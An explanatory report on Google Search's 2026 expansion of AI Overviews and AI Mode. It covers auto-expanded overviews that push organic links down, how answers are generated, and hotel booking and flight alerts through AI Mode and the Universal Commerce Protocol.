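# Google's August 2026 expansion of AI Mode and AI Overviews in Search

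## What are AI Overviews and AI Mode?

AI Overviews and AI Mode are features of Google Search in which a generative AI model writes an answer to the user's query. An AI Overview is a summary with source links that appears on the ordinary results page for some queries, usually at the top. AI Mode replaces the list of results with a generated answer, and users can ask follow-up questions. Both features run on Gemini, Google's family of large language models, and retrieve information from the same index of web pages as the rest of Search.

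### The results page and what Google added to it

The results page is what Google returns for a query. Its core has long been the organic results, which are unpaid links to websites, ranked by Google and each shown with a title and a short extract from the page. People in the industry still call them the "ten blue links". The page also includes advertisements, which businesses pay for and Google labels as sponsored. A search for hotels in Chicago might bring up a few advertisements, a map with room prices, and then organic links to the hotels' own sites, a newspaper's travel guide and several online travel agencies. Online travel agencies, such as Booking.com and Expedia, are websites that sell rooms or tickets on behalf of hotels and airlines.

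For some queries, Google also shows an information box that answers the question directly, such as a dictionary box that defines a word or a knowledge panel that gives basic facts about a person or place. If the user then leaves without visiting an outside website from the results page, the search is called a zero-click search. (Studies differ on whether a click on an advertisement counts, which matters when comparing their figures.) Zero-click searches are therefore older than generative AI, and so is the unease they cause among publishers, meaning any sites that produce content and depend on visitors, from newspapers to reference works and review sites. But a generated summary can address almost any question, including ones for which Google never built a box. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Definitions Box Tests Swapping In AI Overviews* (2025) also documented a test in which an AI Overview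 replaced the dictionary box.

An AI Overview is a passage of prose with links to web pages meant to support it. Google says in *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, that the purpose is to give people the gist of a complicated topic and a starting point for exploring links. The summary appears above the organic results, and Google's ads can appear above or next to it. Before August 2026, Google normally showed only part of a long AI Overview until the user clicked "Show more".

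Many searches produce no AI Overview. Google says its systems show one when it would add something to the ordinary results and they have high confidence in the answer, and that they hold back on sensitive or fast-moving topics. It does not publish the criteria, so outsiders can learn the pattern only by running many searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and found an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, which implies that only about 8% of the sample were questions. People who usually type questions will therefore see AI Overviews far more often than the overall figure suggests. The 13.7% figure is not an estimate for all Google searches, because the study used only queries that were rising in popularity that day and ran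 every search from one location in Virginia, through a browser with no history.

Users do not choose to see AI Overviews. On its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google describes the summaries as a core feature, like knowledge panels, that users cannot turn off. They can, however, apply a "Web" filter to a given page of results to see only plain links.

Users originally had to seek out AI Mode, which has its own tab in Search next to Images, Videos and Shopping (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). It answers in prose instead of a ranked list of results, and users can narrow a request with follow-ups ("cheaper", "closer to the station") without starting again. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, has said that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting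 Search*).

Users no longer have to open the AI Mode tab to reach AI Mode, and they can end up there without having decided to use it. Since January 2026, asking a follow-up question to an AI Overview has taken them straight into AI Mode, and since May 2026 there has also been a shortcut under the search box. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026) reported that in the January version, clicking "Show more" opened a new screen over the results, which users had to close with a small X to get the links back. AI Mode keeps the context of the AI Overview, so someone who has just read about lawn weeds can ask "and without chemicals?" without mentioning the lawn again.

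### How Google produces an answer

Google has published an outline of the process, which is much the same for both features. For an AI Overview, Google first decides whether to show one. The system then turns the query into several searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's guidance on generative AI features gives the example of a user who types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The model might generate further queries about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing weeds, and the system runs these at the same time. Solis's *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique* quotes Google's description of the AI Mode version, which breaks a question into subtopics and issues many queries at once.

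Google's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from the Search index, the store of pages that Google's software has already visited and catalogued. To be eligible, a page must be in that index and able to appear in normal results with an extract, and its site must not have opted out of the generative features. Because of the extra searches, a gardening site that doesn't rank for the user's original query may still become a source if it ranks well for the one about prevention. This probably helps explain why AI Overviews often cite websites missing from the first page of results.

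The system also draws on data that businesses supply and update, because a web page that Google's software read last week can't reliably show tonight's room rate. Shops can send Google their product listings, and local businesses can maintain a profile with their details. Byers (2026) says in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* that AI Mode shows the latest flight prices from more than 300 partner airlines and travel sites. Xu and colleagues say that AI Overviews also work with the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

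A Gemini model then reads the retrieved material and writes a single response from it. In the lawn example, the response might cover herbicides, then chemical-free methods, then how to stop the weeds coming back, even if no single page covers all three. The system then attaches links to pages that support the text. According to Xu and colleagues, these links are intended to let readers trace every claim to a specific retrieved source.

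The general name for this arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. It distinguishes these features from chatbots that answer from memory alone, though many chatbots can now search the web too. A language model's "memory" is the set of numerical parameters produced by training on a very large body of text. A model that relies only on those parameters can write fluently about lawns, but it has no information about anything that happened after its training ended, and it cannot reliably identify the source of a given statement. A grounded model also receives the retrieved pages as input.

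Training explains how the model can write a readable paragraph, but according to Google, the content comes from pages fetched at the moment of the search. Critics sometimes confuse the roles of training and retrieval. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *Why Google's New AI-Saturated Search Page Will Be A Disaster* (2026), attributes the answers to the billions of pages that Google's model took in during training. His other concern, that the model may introduce errors of its own while it summarises, is still valid. Grounding the model in fetched pages gives it good material but does not force each sentence to match those pages, and Google's own help page warns that AI Overviews will make mistakes.

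### How many people use them

The latest figure for AI Overviews is more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, which EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) attributes to Google. The company reported more than 2 billion in July 2025. AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly active users in July 2026, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google has not disclosed how many people use both, so the two figures can't be added to get a total number of users. Neither figure includes the Gemini app, Google's separate chatbot.

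The two counts also measure different things. Because AI Overviews appear unasked, the 2.5 billion figure measures exposure and gives little indication of how many people want or read them. The AI Mode figure seems closer to a count of people who chose to use the feature, but less so now that a follow-up question leads there. A monthly count also gives the same weight to someone who used AI Mode once as to someone who uses it all day.

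AI Mode looks smaller when measured by its share of searches. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, based on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. Prompts per session had more than doubled since January. AI Mode is growing fast and people are staying in it longer, but on this evidence the great majority of Google searches still take place entirely on the ordinary results page, which is why its layout matters so much to publishers.

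### From experiment to default

Google first put generated answers into Search in May 2023, in an experiment called Search Generative Experience. Only people who signed up through Search Labs, Google's testing programme, saw them. In May 2024 the company renamed the summaries AI Overviews and began showing them to users in the United States without requiring them to sign up. Xu and colleagues report that AI Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories by 2025.

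AI Mode went through the same stages in less time. Google opened it as a test in March 2025 and launched it across the United States that May at I/O, its annual developer conference. That week, Google moved both features to a custom version of Gemini 2.5 and said it would try out new capabilities in AI Mode first. On 7 October 2025, Google expanded AI Mode to more than 40 additional countries and territories, bringing the total to over 200, according to the timeline in PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on search advertising. Google added travel planning and restaurant reservations in November.

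Google joined the two products during 2026. It added the link from AI Overviews into AI Mode in January and introduced a larger redesign at I/O on 19 May. PPC Land (2026) described the new search box as the first redesign in more than 25 years. The box grows as the user types, suggests ways to complete a question, and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs as well as words. AI Mode switched to a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gained its shortcut under the box, according to 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026).

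In late August, the ordinary Search page still showed organic results below the AI Overview, though people who run websites complained about how far down the results were. Moody had taken the redesign as the end of the ten blue links, because a screenshot in Google's announcement showed them squeezed into a small panel at the right of the screen. That was premature for Search in general, but Google was moving in the direction Moody described. By July, Pichai was speaking of AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless Search experience".

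On 27 August 2026, Google announced three travel functions for AI Mode: flight price alerts, prices in airline miles and hotel points, and hotel booking, which was at first limited to the United States and to English. The next day, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) reported that Google had confirmed that some queries may produce expanded AI Overviews, which open at full length without a click on "Show more". 9to5Google found that these appeared consistently for definitions, where the generated answer filled the screen and the links to other websites were below it.

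## What changed when AI Overviews began to open at full length?

The change became publicly known when Chris Long, co-founder of the search-optimisation agency Nectiv, posted the results page for the query "algorithmic" on X on 27 August 2026, the day Google announced the travel functions. He wrote that Google was now revealing the AI Mode prompt box "BY DEFAULT for some queries". Google had not announced the change, so what outsiders know comes from people like Long, who ran searches and compared pages, and from Google's short replies to reporters.

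### One search, before and after

Before the change, a desktop search for a word like "algorithmic" normally showed the first few lines of an AI Overview, a "Show more" button, and then the organic results. According to Android Authority's *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (2026), users had to click that button to see the "Ask anything" text box, where typing a question starts a conversation in AI Mode.

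In Long's example, the button is gone and the full answer appears without a click. The "Ask anything" box sits below the answer, followed by the organic results. Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable, got the same kind of page the next day. In *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* (2026), he compared the fuller answer to one from AI Mode and called the change "not good for publishers". The Verge's *Google further buries search results under AI mode* describes the same layout and warns of "a lot of scrolling".

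Google had therefore changed two things at once. The longer answer pushes the first organic result further down the page. The open box now lets searchers who have finished reading ask Google another question just by typing, which is easier than scrolling to the organic results and choosing a link.

The searcher is still on the ordinary results page, with organic results further down, and enters AI Mode only by asking a follow-up question. Schwartz's headline, which had Google "pushing searchers into AI Mode", therefore overstates the change a little. Nothing in the reports suggests that Google changed its ranking. A dictionary site that came first among the organic results for "algorithmic" presumably still does, but below a much longer answer, so a site owner who watches only ranking positions could miss the change.

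### What Google said about it

Google said on 28 August that AI Overviews "may dynamically expand" for topics where its systems determine that this is most useful. PinMeTo, which sells software for managing business listings, attributes the statement to Google spokesperson Jennifer Kutz in *Google auto-expands AI Overviews, burying organic links*, its summary of The Verge's reporting.

Robby Stein, a vice-president of product for Google Search, told Schwartz in a reply that if a user has already started scrolling, "the expansion stops to keep your ..." (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*). Stein said that Google was still testing and tuning the feature and would refine it in response to feedback.

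Because scrolling stops the expansion, the AI Overview probably starts short and lengthens after the page appears. Without this rule, the growing text would push down everything beneath it, and a person about to click the second organic result would see it move away from the pointer. The rule also means that someone who scrolls quickly can keep something close to the old page, so two people who type the same word may see different layouts.

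Google said it made the change because its own research showed that users find Search more helpful with the new format and "engage deeper in follow-up exploration". It has not published the research, so outsiders can't tell how many people took part, which queries they used, how Google measured helpfulness, or what it compared the new format with.

The part about follow-up exploration is also ambiguous. It could mean that people visited more websites after reading the longer answer, or equally that they asked more questions in AI Mode. More questions would be unsurprising, since Google had just put the question box in front of people who previously had to click to find it. The two readings have opposite implications for publishers. The statement doesn't include a claim that visits to websites went up, though that would have been the obvious reply to publishers' complaints.

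Google had justified an earlier step in much the same way. When it connected AI Overviews to AI Mode in January, Stein wrote that people in its tests preferred "an experience that flows naturally into a conversation", as Search Engine Roundtable reported. In May, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said that people did not want just AI or just the web, and that "They want a mix of both", according to GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026). A page with an expanded AI Overview is still a mix, because it contains a generated answer and a list of links, but Google changed the proportions, which Reid did not address in that remark.

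### Which searches, and on which devices

Definitions were the clearest case from the start. Android Authority's writer asked desktop Search to define several terms and got an expanded AI Overview for every one, many of which filled the whole browser window. On 31 August, Schoon (2026) called the change "now widely applied" in *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries*.

Apart from searches for definitions, nobody has established which searches open a full-length AI Overview. According to PinMeTo, The Verge found that the behaviour was inconsistent across searches and browsers. This may be because Google was showing the format to only some users, its systems scored similar queries differently, or a tester scrolled too soon. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies without knowing Google's criteria.

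Definitions may stand out partly because they are easy to test. Anyone can type "define" and a word, then do the same for fifty more. Other topics where Google's systems might favour a long answer are harder to sample. The early reports therefore show that the format existed and that definitions triggered it, but they are weak evidence of how often other searches did.

Android Authority found that the same searches on a phone still returned the shortened version, and the "Ask anything" box appeared only after a tap on "See more". But phones already had their own route from an AI Overview into AI Mode, which Google had introduced seven months earlier.

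### The steps that led here

In the autumn of 2025, Google was separately testing AI Overviews as answers to definition searches and a shorter path from an AI Overview into AI Mode. The "algorithmic" page combined both ideas.

In the definition test, an AI Overview replaced the dictionary box. Schwartz reproduced it on a desktop computer in November 2025, and Search Engine Roundtable showed the two versions side by side. A Reddit user had posted about the test a couple of months earlier.

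Searchers who wanted only a quick meaning could already get it from the box without visiting a dictionary website. The AI Overview competes for readers who want more than the dictionary entry, such as examples or an explanation of how people use the term. Those readers had more reason to go on to a reference site, but a full-length generated answer can give them much of what they would find there.

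Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Test* (2025) on a trial in which the "Show more" button in AI Overviews took searchers directly into AI Mode. At the time, the button usually loaded more text and a scrollable row of source links. Schwartz couldn't reproduce the change on 6 October, though two other search specialists had recorded it on video.

In January 2026, Google launched a milder version of this change, which linked follow-up questions to AI Mode and at first worked only on mobile. To reach AI Mode, phone users still had to tap "Show more" and then ask a question. The expanded AI Overview later removed the first step on desktop.

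Accounts differ on where AI Overviews ended and AI Mode began. SE Ranking's *Google's AI Overviews*, a guide from a company that sells search-optimisation software, describes the mobile screen behind "Show more" as the AI Mode chat interface. Search Engine Roundtable described it as a screen laid over the results, with AI Mode starting when the searcher asks a follow-up question. The difference may hardly matter to searchers, since in both accounts tapping "Show more" covers the organic results.

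Google kept testing variations through the spring. SE Ranking reports an April desktop test in which clicking "Show more" turned the page into something like AI Mode, but Google did not roll it out broadly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Ask Anything Box Sticks As You Scroll* (2026) describes another April test, in which the question box stayed on screen as the searcher scrolled past the AI Overview, so even people reading the organic links could enter AI Mode from it.

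The content of AI Overviews was also becoming more like that of AI Mode. Southern (2026), in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*, reported on 19 August that Google had begun to bring its "generative UI" to AI Overviews. Generative UI builds a custom visual layout or an interactive tool for an answer, and Google had launched it in AI Mode the year before. Long posted his screenshot eight days after Southern's report.

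Given this history, the August change was less abrupt than the first reactions suggest. Searchers can still scroll to the organic results below the expanded AI Overview, whereas the 2025 button test took people off the results page and the January phone screen covered the results until the user closed it. However, the expanded overview opens without any action by the searcher, while the earlier designs waited for a tap.

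### What happened after August

A month later, Schwartz (2026) still saw the "Show more" button on an AI Overview, while two other people saw a version labeled "Loading...". In *Google Testing Replacing Show More Button On AI Overviews With Loading*, he adds that Google had tried the label "Enter AI Mode" earlier in the year and dropped it. A "Loading..." label would suit an answer that lengthens by itself, but Google has not explained its purpose.

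In October, Google changed the links inside the answers. *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources in both AI Mode and AI Overviews. *Google Boosts News And Link Visibility in AI Mode* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that contextual links would appear more often and higher in the generated text.

Better citations matter more on an expanded page because the links inside the answer are now the first that many searchers will see. They may compensate some publishers for the lower position of the organic results, but not necessarily those whose results moved down, since AI Overviews often cite sites that are missing from the first page of results. A dictionary that ranks first for a word but isn't cited in the answer gains nothing from better citations.

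On 11 November the search consultant Glenn Gabe wrote that definitions now seemed to open fully expanded by default, and called it a "Big heads-up for sites providing definitions and meanings". Schwartz reported that Google was now doing this for all definition searches. In his example, a search for "define expandable", the AI Overview filled the screen, so users had to scroll to see the web results.

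This is puzzling because, ten weeks earlier, Android Authority had found the same thing for every definition it tried. Gabe thought the change was new, because he had checked saved copies of results pages and found that the AI Overviews for these searches had been collapsed or absent until recently.

Most likely, the August version reached only some searchers or some kinds of definition query, and Google widened it in the autumn. Google could instead have switched the format off and later restored it, which would fit Stein's remark about constant testing. Schwartz inferred "all definition searches" from the searches he and Gabe had looked at, and the only Google statement in his report is Stein's from August. Schwartz does not say whether phones now behave like desktop computers.

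It is also unclear whether Google has dropped the dictionary box. In the November example, an AI Overview appears where the box used to be, and Gabe's saved pages indicate that for some words the AI Overview began appearing only recently. The replacement that Google was testing in 2025 seems to have become the normal result for people who type "define" and a word. But Google has not announced that it is retiring the box, which may still appear for some words, languages or countries.

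In November, however, two days after his post on definitions, Gabe found a results page with no AI Mode tab and no "Ask anything" box in its AI Overview (Schwartz, *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, 2026). About ten days earlier, the AI Mode button had been missing from Google's homepage in another apparent test. Schwartz couldn't reproduce Gabe's results page. Some observers suspected Google was testing the effect on advertising income, while Schwartz thought it might be one of Google's routine tests of hiding features from some users.

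If Google adopted that design, it would undo only half of the August change. The route into AI Mode would disappear, but a long answer without a question box would still push the organic results down. The design has been seen only once so far, which doesn't show that Google is retreating from either part of the change.

### How many searches are affected

Google has not said what share of searches produce an expanded AI Overview, and it has not published its criteria for expanding them or a list of the countries and devices involved. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews for 13.7% of the trending queries they ran in the spring. If that rate held for searches in general, at most about one search in seven could produce an expanded AI Overview. The true share would be lower because many AI Overviews still open in the short form.

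That estimate is weak for definition searches in particular. People look up words like "algorithmic" at a fairly steady rate, so a sample of trending queries probably contained few of them. The sample also predates the change, and Gabe's saved pages suggest Google has since added AI Overviews to some definition searches that had none.

Even an exact figure for all searches would be little help in judging the effect on the most exposed sites. Searches for definitions could be a small fraction of Google searches and still bring in a large part of a dictionary's visitors. Such a site would learn more from the share of its own incoming queries that now open with a full-length answer.

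## How do trip planning and hotel booking in AI Mode work?

On the day Long posted his screenshot, Google announced that people in the United States could book a hotel room without leaving AI Mode. The traveller describes the trip, picks a hotel and a seller, and pays with Google Pay. Google then passes the order and payment details to the seller, a hotel company or online travel agency, which makes the sale. Google also announced flight price alerts and prices in points, but travellers still have to buy the ticket or redeem the points on another company's site.

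### The request and the list of hotels

Tom's Guide's *AI Mode in Google Search just got better at helping you plan* suggests asking for a good hotel in Nashville, Tennessee, for about $2,000, near the Ryman Auditorium and two other places in the city. In an ordinary hotel search, a traveller would set a price filter and then compare locations on the map. The sample request omits the dates and number of guests, which a hotel needs to quote a price, and $2,000 could be the budget for one night or for the whole stay. The traveller can add these details in follow-up messages.

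AI Mode then returns a visual list of hotels with guest reviews and the main points of comparison, according to Byers, a product manager for Google Search. For Google's ordinary hotel search, a company help page says that hotels, online travel agencies and price-comparison sites send Google their prices, which Google supplements with data from around the web. AI Mode presumably uses the same information. Google requires the hotel prices that sellers submit to include taxes and fees and to match the total on the seller's own booking page.

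Hotel reviews come from people signed in to Google Search or Maps and from other companies that license their reviews to Google. Google does not verify the licensed reviews, and a hotel's average star rating counts only reviews by Google users. Details of rooms and amenities come from hotels and their websites, outside companies, users and Google's own research.

As far as Google has disclosed, no seller has learned anything about the traveller at this point. Google has the whole conversation. In ordinary hotel search, it may also personalise results using recent searches and, for signed-in users, previous bookings.

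### Choosing a seller

If the traveller chooses a Hilton near the Ryman, AI Mode lists the companies selling its rooms, which include Hilton and possibly Booking.com and Expedia. A "Continue on Google" button appears next to sellers that have connected their booking systems to Google's. Byers told PhocusWire, a travel-technology news site, that the list also includes sellers without such a connection. Their links lead to their own websites. Google had told PhocusWire in November 2025 that it would not pick a seller for the traveller.

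The seller a traveller chooses determines whose cancellation terms apply, which company charges the card and whom to call if something goes wrong. A traveller who picks Expedia's offer for the Hilton is Expedia's customer for that booking, even though Hilton provides the room.

An independent hotel can be booked through AI Mode without connecting to Google itself if it sells rooms through one of the connected agencies, according to *Google Confirms Agentic Hotel Booking Is Now in Testing* (Emily, 2026), a post for the travel-marketing agency Propellic. Someone who wants to book directly with the hotel still has to go to its website.

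### Room, terms and payment

After clicking "Continue on Google", the traveller picks a room type, reviews details such as the cancellation policy, and pays. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for hotels that want to connect adds that the traveller reviews or fills in the guest details, room preferences and number of occupants, and that the seller's system recalculates the rate, taxes and fees. For instance, adding a third guest might raise the price.

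Google checks the price and availability with the seller's system before it enables the final "Book" button. Without that check, the traveller could book a room that someone else had just taken or pay a rate the seller had since changed. The traveller also has to accept the seller's terms and conditions, the same ones that apply to reservations on the seller's own site.

Google wrote these rules for sellers that use its Universal Commerce Protocol. Some launch partners connected in other ways, so the details may differ for them, but the main steps are the same and all of them use Google Pay.

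Google Pay supplies the traveller's saved card. The seller receives the card details in a protected form, called a payment token, which its payment processor must be able to handle. The seller doesn't need to accept Google Pay on its own website, and it can restrict which types of card it takes for these bookings. The booking data also include a payment schedule, so the format appears to allow deposits or later payment.

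The hotel or booking site, not Google, is the merchant of record, meaning it legally makes the sale and is responsible for the payment. It takes the money and sends the confirmation.

### Complaints, changes and personal data

The seller also handles customer service. If the Nashville traveller needs to move the stay by a day, the request goes to Hilton or Expedia, whichever sold the room. *How to change or cancel your hotel reservation*, a general Google help page, says Google can't directly assist with changes and cancellations, though it does offer help to people who booked on Google and can't find their reservation details.

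PhocusWire reported that Byers left open a change in this division of labour and saw long-term promise in Google helping with "some of those other parts of the journey". That sounds more like help with changes and questions than a plan to become the seller. Google has also said that it does not intend to become an online travel agency, according to Skift's *Google Clarifies Its Agentic AI Booking Plans*.

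Byers said that sellers receive only the data relevant to the booking. This is roughly what a guest would enter in a booking form, such as their name, the dates, the room and any special requests. Byers also said that Google does not share the traveller's earlier searches or the AI Mode conversation, so the seller does not learn that the traveller asked about the Ryman or which other hotels were on the list.

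The seller keeps the booking data and, according to Google, has the customer's information just as it would after a direct booking. The usual consent rules for marketing apply, and Google plans to add a step for travellers to agree to marketing messages while they book. Byers's assurance covers what Google passes to sellers, but not what Google keeps from the conversation or how Google uses it.

### Partners and limits at launch

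Search Engine Journal's *Google Starts Rolling Out Hotel Booking In AI Mode* lists ten launch partners. Five are booking sites (Booking.com, Expedia, Hotels.com, Priceline and Trip.com) and five are hotel companies (Choice Hotels International, Hilton, IHG Hotels & Resorts, Marriott International and Wyndham Hotels & Resorts). Booking.com and Priceline have the same owner, as do Expedia and Hotels.com. Google said the partners would become available over the weeks after 27 August, so some may not have been available on the first day.

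The feature began in the United States, in English, for people signed in to a Google account. Emily, describing the test version earlier that month, adds that users needed a payment method saved in Google Pay and a US address. These conditions apply to the traveller. Google did not say in its announcement whether the hotel also had to be in the United States.

The first published version of the protocol for hotels also limits each booking to one room, and Google mentions multi-room bookings only as a possible extension. If that limit applies in AI Mode, a family that needs two rooms would have to book twice, and the second room could sell out before they reserve it.

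### The Universal Commerce Protocol

To complete a booking, Google's systems have to exchange data with the seller's reservation system. If every AI service built its own connection to every seller, five services and ten sellers would need 50 connections. With a shared format, each of the 15 companies would have to build only one.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is Google's attempt at such a format. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) presented it on 11 January as an open-source standard for "agentic commerce", in which software agents shop on a person's behalf. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Other AI services can adopt it, though Google built the first implementation for AI Mode and Gemini.

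Handa and Gupta, who both work on commerce at Google, demonstrate the protocol with an imaginary flower shop:

1. The shop publishes a file at a standard address on its server. The file lists what the server can do, such as take orders and apply discounts, and which payment methods it accepts.
2. A shopping agent reads the file, so nobody has to program it for this particular shop.
3. The agent sends an order for a bouquet of roses. The shop's server opens a checkout session and replies with a reference number and a total of $35.
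4. The agent submits a discount code under the same reference number, and the server replies with a new total of $31.50.

The seller's server calculates the price at every step, which lets the seller control its prices and rules while the customer sees only Google's screens.

Google also has a separate shopping feature called agentic checkout, in which an agent makes the purchase on the merchant's website, according to a Google help page for merchants. UCP instead lets the agent exchange data directly with the merchant's system, so neither a person nor an agent has to go through the merchant's web pages.

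A hotel room is harder to sell this way than a bouquet. Its price depends on the dates, the number of guests and often the cancellation terms, and the seller has to know who will be staying, so the protocol needed additions for hotels. Google said in *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* in May 2026 that it would extend UCP to hotel booking and food delivery, and that people would be able to book hotels in AI Mode in the coming months. Amadeus, which supplies technology to hotels and other travel companies, is helping to develop the hotel version.

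Byers told PhocusWire that hotel booking launched with "a mix of integration paths", not just UCP, because Google had been piloting different ways to bring hotels online. He said UCP would become the common platform as the service grew.

The timing probably explains much of this. Google was already working with six of the partners in November 2025, two months before it announced UCP for retail. For part of 2026, the protocol's website still listed the detailed hotel specifications as "coming soon", and Google offered hotels a waitlist. Partners that were ready to test had good reason to use whichever connection they could get working first.

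Hospitality Net's *Hotels in the cart* observed in the spring that Google seemed to have described two systems, a partner arrangement in November and a retail protocol in May, and that nobody outside Google could tell whether they would merge. Byers's answer also makes clear that Google started with more than one route and intends to bring them together under UCP. Google has not said which of the ten partners use which route.

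### Flight alerts and prices in points

Google Flights has offered price alerts for years, but travellers can now set them up in an AI Mode conversation. Android Authority's *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* (2026) gives the example of someone planning a week in Tokyo who has found a couple of suitable flights but thinks they are too expensive. The traveller types something like "track these flight prices for me" and confirms, and Google emails them when the price changes.

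The alerts work in more than 180 countries and territories, but not in the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Google gave no reason for the exclusion, though European law limits how Google presents travel services.

If the fare to Tokyo drops, the traveller gets an alert but has to buy the ticket from the airline or a booking site, because AI Mode has no checkout for flights.

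AI Mode can also show flight and hotel prices in loyalty points. Google's example is a nonstop return flight from Atlanta to Miami paid for with American Airlines miles. The prices come directly from the companies that run the loyalty programmes, which at launch were Alaska Airlines and Hawaiian Airlines, American Airlines, Choice, Hilton and Wyndham. Google said Accor, Hyatt, LATAM Airlines, Lufthansa Group and Air France-KLM's Flying Blue would follow within weeks. The function is available wherever AI Mode is, although Google notes that some of the features it showed are unavailable in the European Economic Area.

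The partners for hotel booking and for points prices differ. Marriott and IHG accept bookings through AI Mode but are on neither list for points prices. Hyatt and Accor are due to show points prices but are not booking partners.

Google Pay handles card payments, but to spend the points, the traveller follows a link to the airline's or hotel company's site. Google doesn't explain why, but presumably it's because only the company that runs the points account can check the balance and deduct from it. Google says agentic checkout in retail also doesn't support loyalty rewards or promotional codes.

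For now, a Nashville traveller who pays Hilton by card can finish the booking on Google, but one who pays with Hilton points has to finish on Hilton's site. Google says it is building a way to link loyalty accounts for hotel bookings, which might eventually remove that step.

### Why flights cannot be booked in AI Mode yet

Google promised both flight and hotel booking when it first described its plans in November 2025. In August 2026, Byers told PhocusWire that the company was "still actively thinking about and looking at flight booking". He gave no date, and PhocusWire did not report a reason for the delay.

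PPC Land attributes the difficulty to the economics of selling airline tickets, fraud controls and complex fares, rather than to weakness in the AI models. All three explanations are plausible. Airlines care which channels they sell through because some cost them more and some make it harder to sell extras such as seats and bags. Fraud controls that look for unusual buying can flag an automated purchase. A single seat may be on sale at several fares with different rules for luggage, changes and refunds, and AI Mode would have to present all of these correctly before the traveller paid.

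Google has offered flight booking before, so these obstacles do not make it impossible. Through an older feature, "Book on Google", some travellers could enter a passenger's name, gender and date of birth on Google's pages, and Google passed the information to the airline or travel agency that sold the ticket. The main problem now is therefore more likely to be agreeing terms with enough airlines, or building connections that handle their fares reliably, than sending them passengers' details.

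Julie Farago, Google's vice-president of engineering for travel and local search, told PhocusWire in 2025 that the company wanted to be "super thoughtful" about travel booking because these purchases tend to be large and infrequent. That applies to hotels too, so it doesn't explain why hotel booking came first.

### From itineraries to a booking button

Google had also tried hotel booking before. Hospitality Today's *Google was never going to save you*, an opinion piece, recounts that "Book on Google" for hotels started in 2015 and closed in May 2022 because few people used it. It worked much like the present arrangement. Travellers could pay with details saved in their Google account, and Google described itself as an intermediary that was not a party to the sale. AI Mode adds the conversation that leads up to the booking. It is not yet clear whether that will make people more willing to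 pay on Google.

The current series of features began with trip planning in Canvas, which *New ways to plan travel with AI in Search* (Farago, 2025) introduced. Canvas is a side panel in AI Mode where users can build a plan and return to it later. It combines current flight and hotel data with photos and reviews from Google Maps and information from websites. It can suggest restaurants based on their distance from the hotel, and users can ask it to weigh one preference against another, such as being near a brunch spot or near hiking trails. Trip planning in Canvas was at first available only on desktop in the United States, to people who had joined the AI Mode experiment in Search Labs.

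In the same week, Google opened restaurant booking in AI Mode to users across the United States. A diner described the meal they wanted, and AI Mode searched several reservation services for available tables. Google called this "agentic" booking, but the diner still followed a link to a service such as OpenTable, Resy or Tock to complete the reservation. Booking event tickets and beauty appointments worked the same way for people in Search Labs.

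Restaurant booking became available in the United Kingdom on 10 April 2026, with eight partners including TheFork and OpenTable (Clemence, *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search*, 2026). It became available in Canada the same day, according to Google's *Booking restaurants in Canada just got easier with AI* (2026).

In May, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode With Direct Hotel Booking Links Inside Responses* (2026) reported that one user had found links to hotels' official websites inside AI Mode answers. Schwartz, who wrote the article, couldn't reproduce the links and thought they might be a test. The links took travellers away from Google to book.

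Google first offered bookings inside AI Mode in a limited US test, which it confirmed to the travel news site Skift in early August. Glenn Fogel, chief executive of Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com and Priceline, told investors that the test reached "a small percentage of their traffic", according to Travel Extra's *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units*. The full launch followed about three weeks later, which left little time to learn from the test. However, PhocusWire refers to a pilot "in recent months", so some form of the test may have started earlier.

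*Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 19 November that the "Continue on Google" button now also appeared on some hotel listings in ordinary Google Search. The button takes travellers into the AI Mode booking process, so someone who searches for "hotels in Nashville" could end up booking through AI Mode without ever having opened it before. Asking a follow-up question to an AI Overview also leads into AI Mode.

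Schwartz did not see the button himself and relied on screenshots that Lluc B. Penycate posted on X, so it is unclear how many people have it. Penycate complained about a different part of the design, a pop-up in AI Mode that promoted Expedia's offer and covered a lower price from the hotel's own website.

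## What did a randomised experiment find about clicks and satisfaction?

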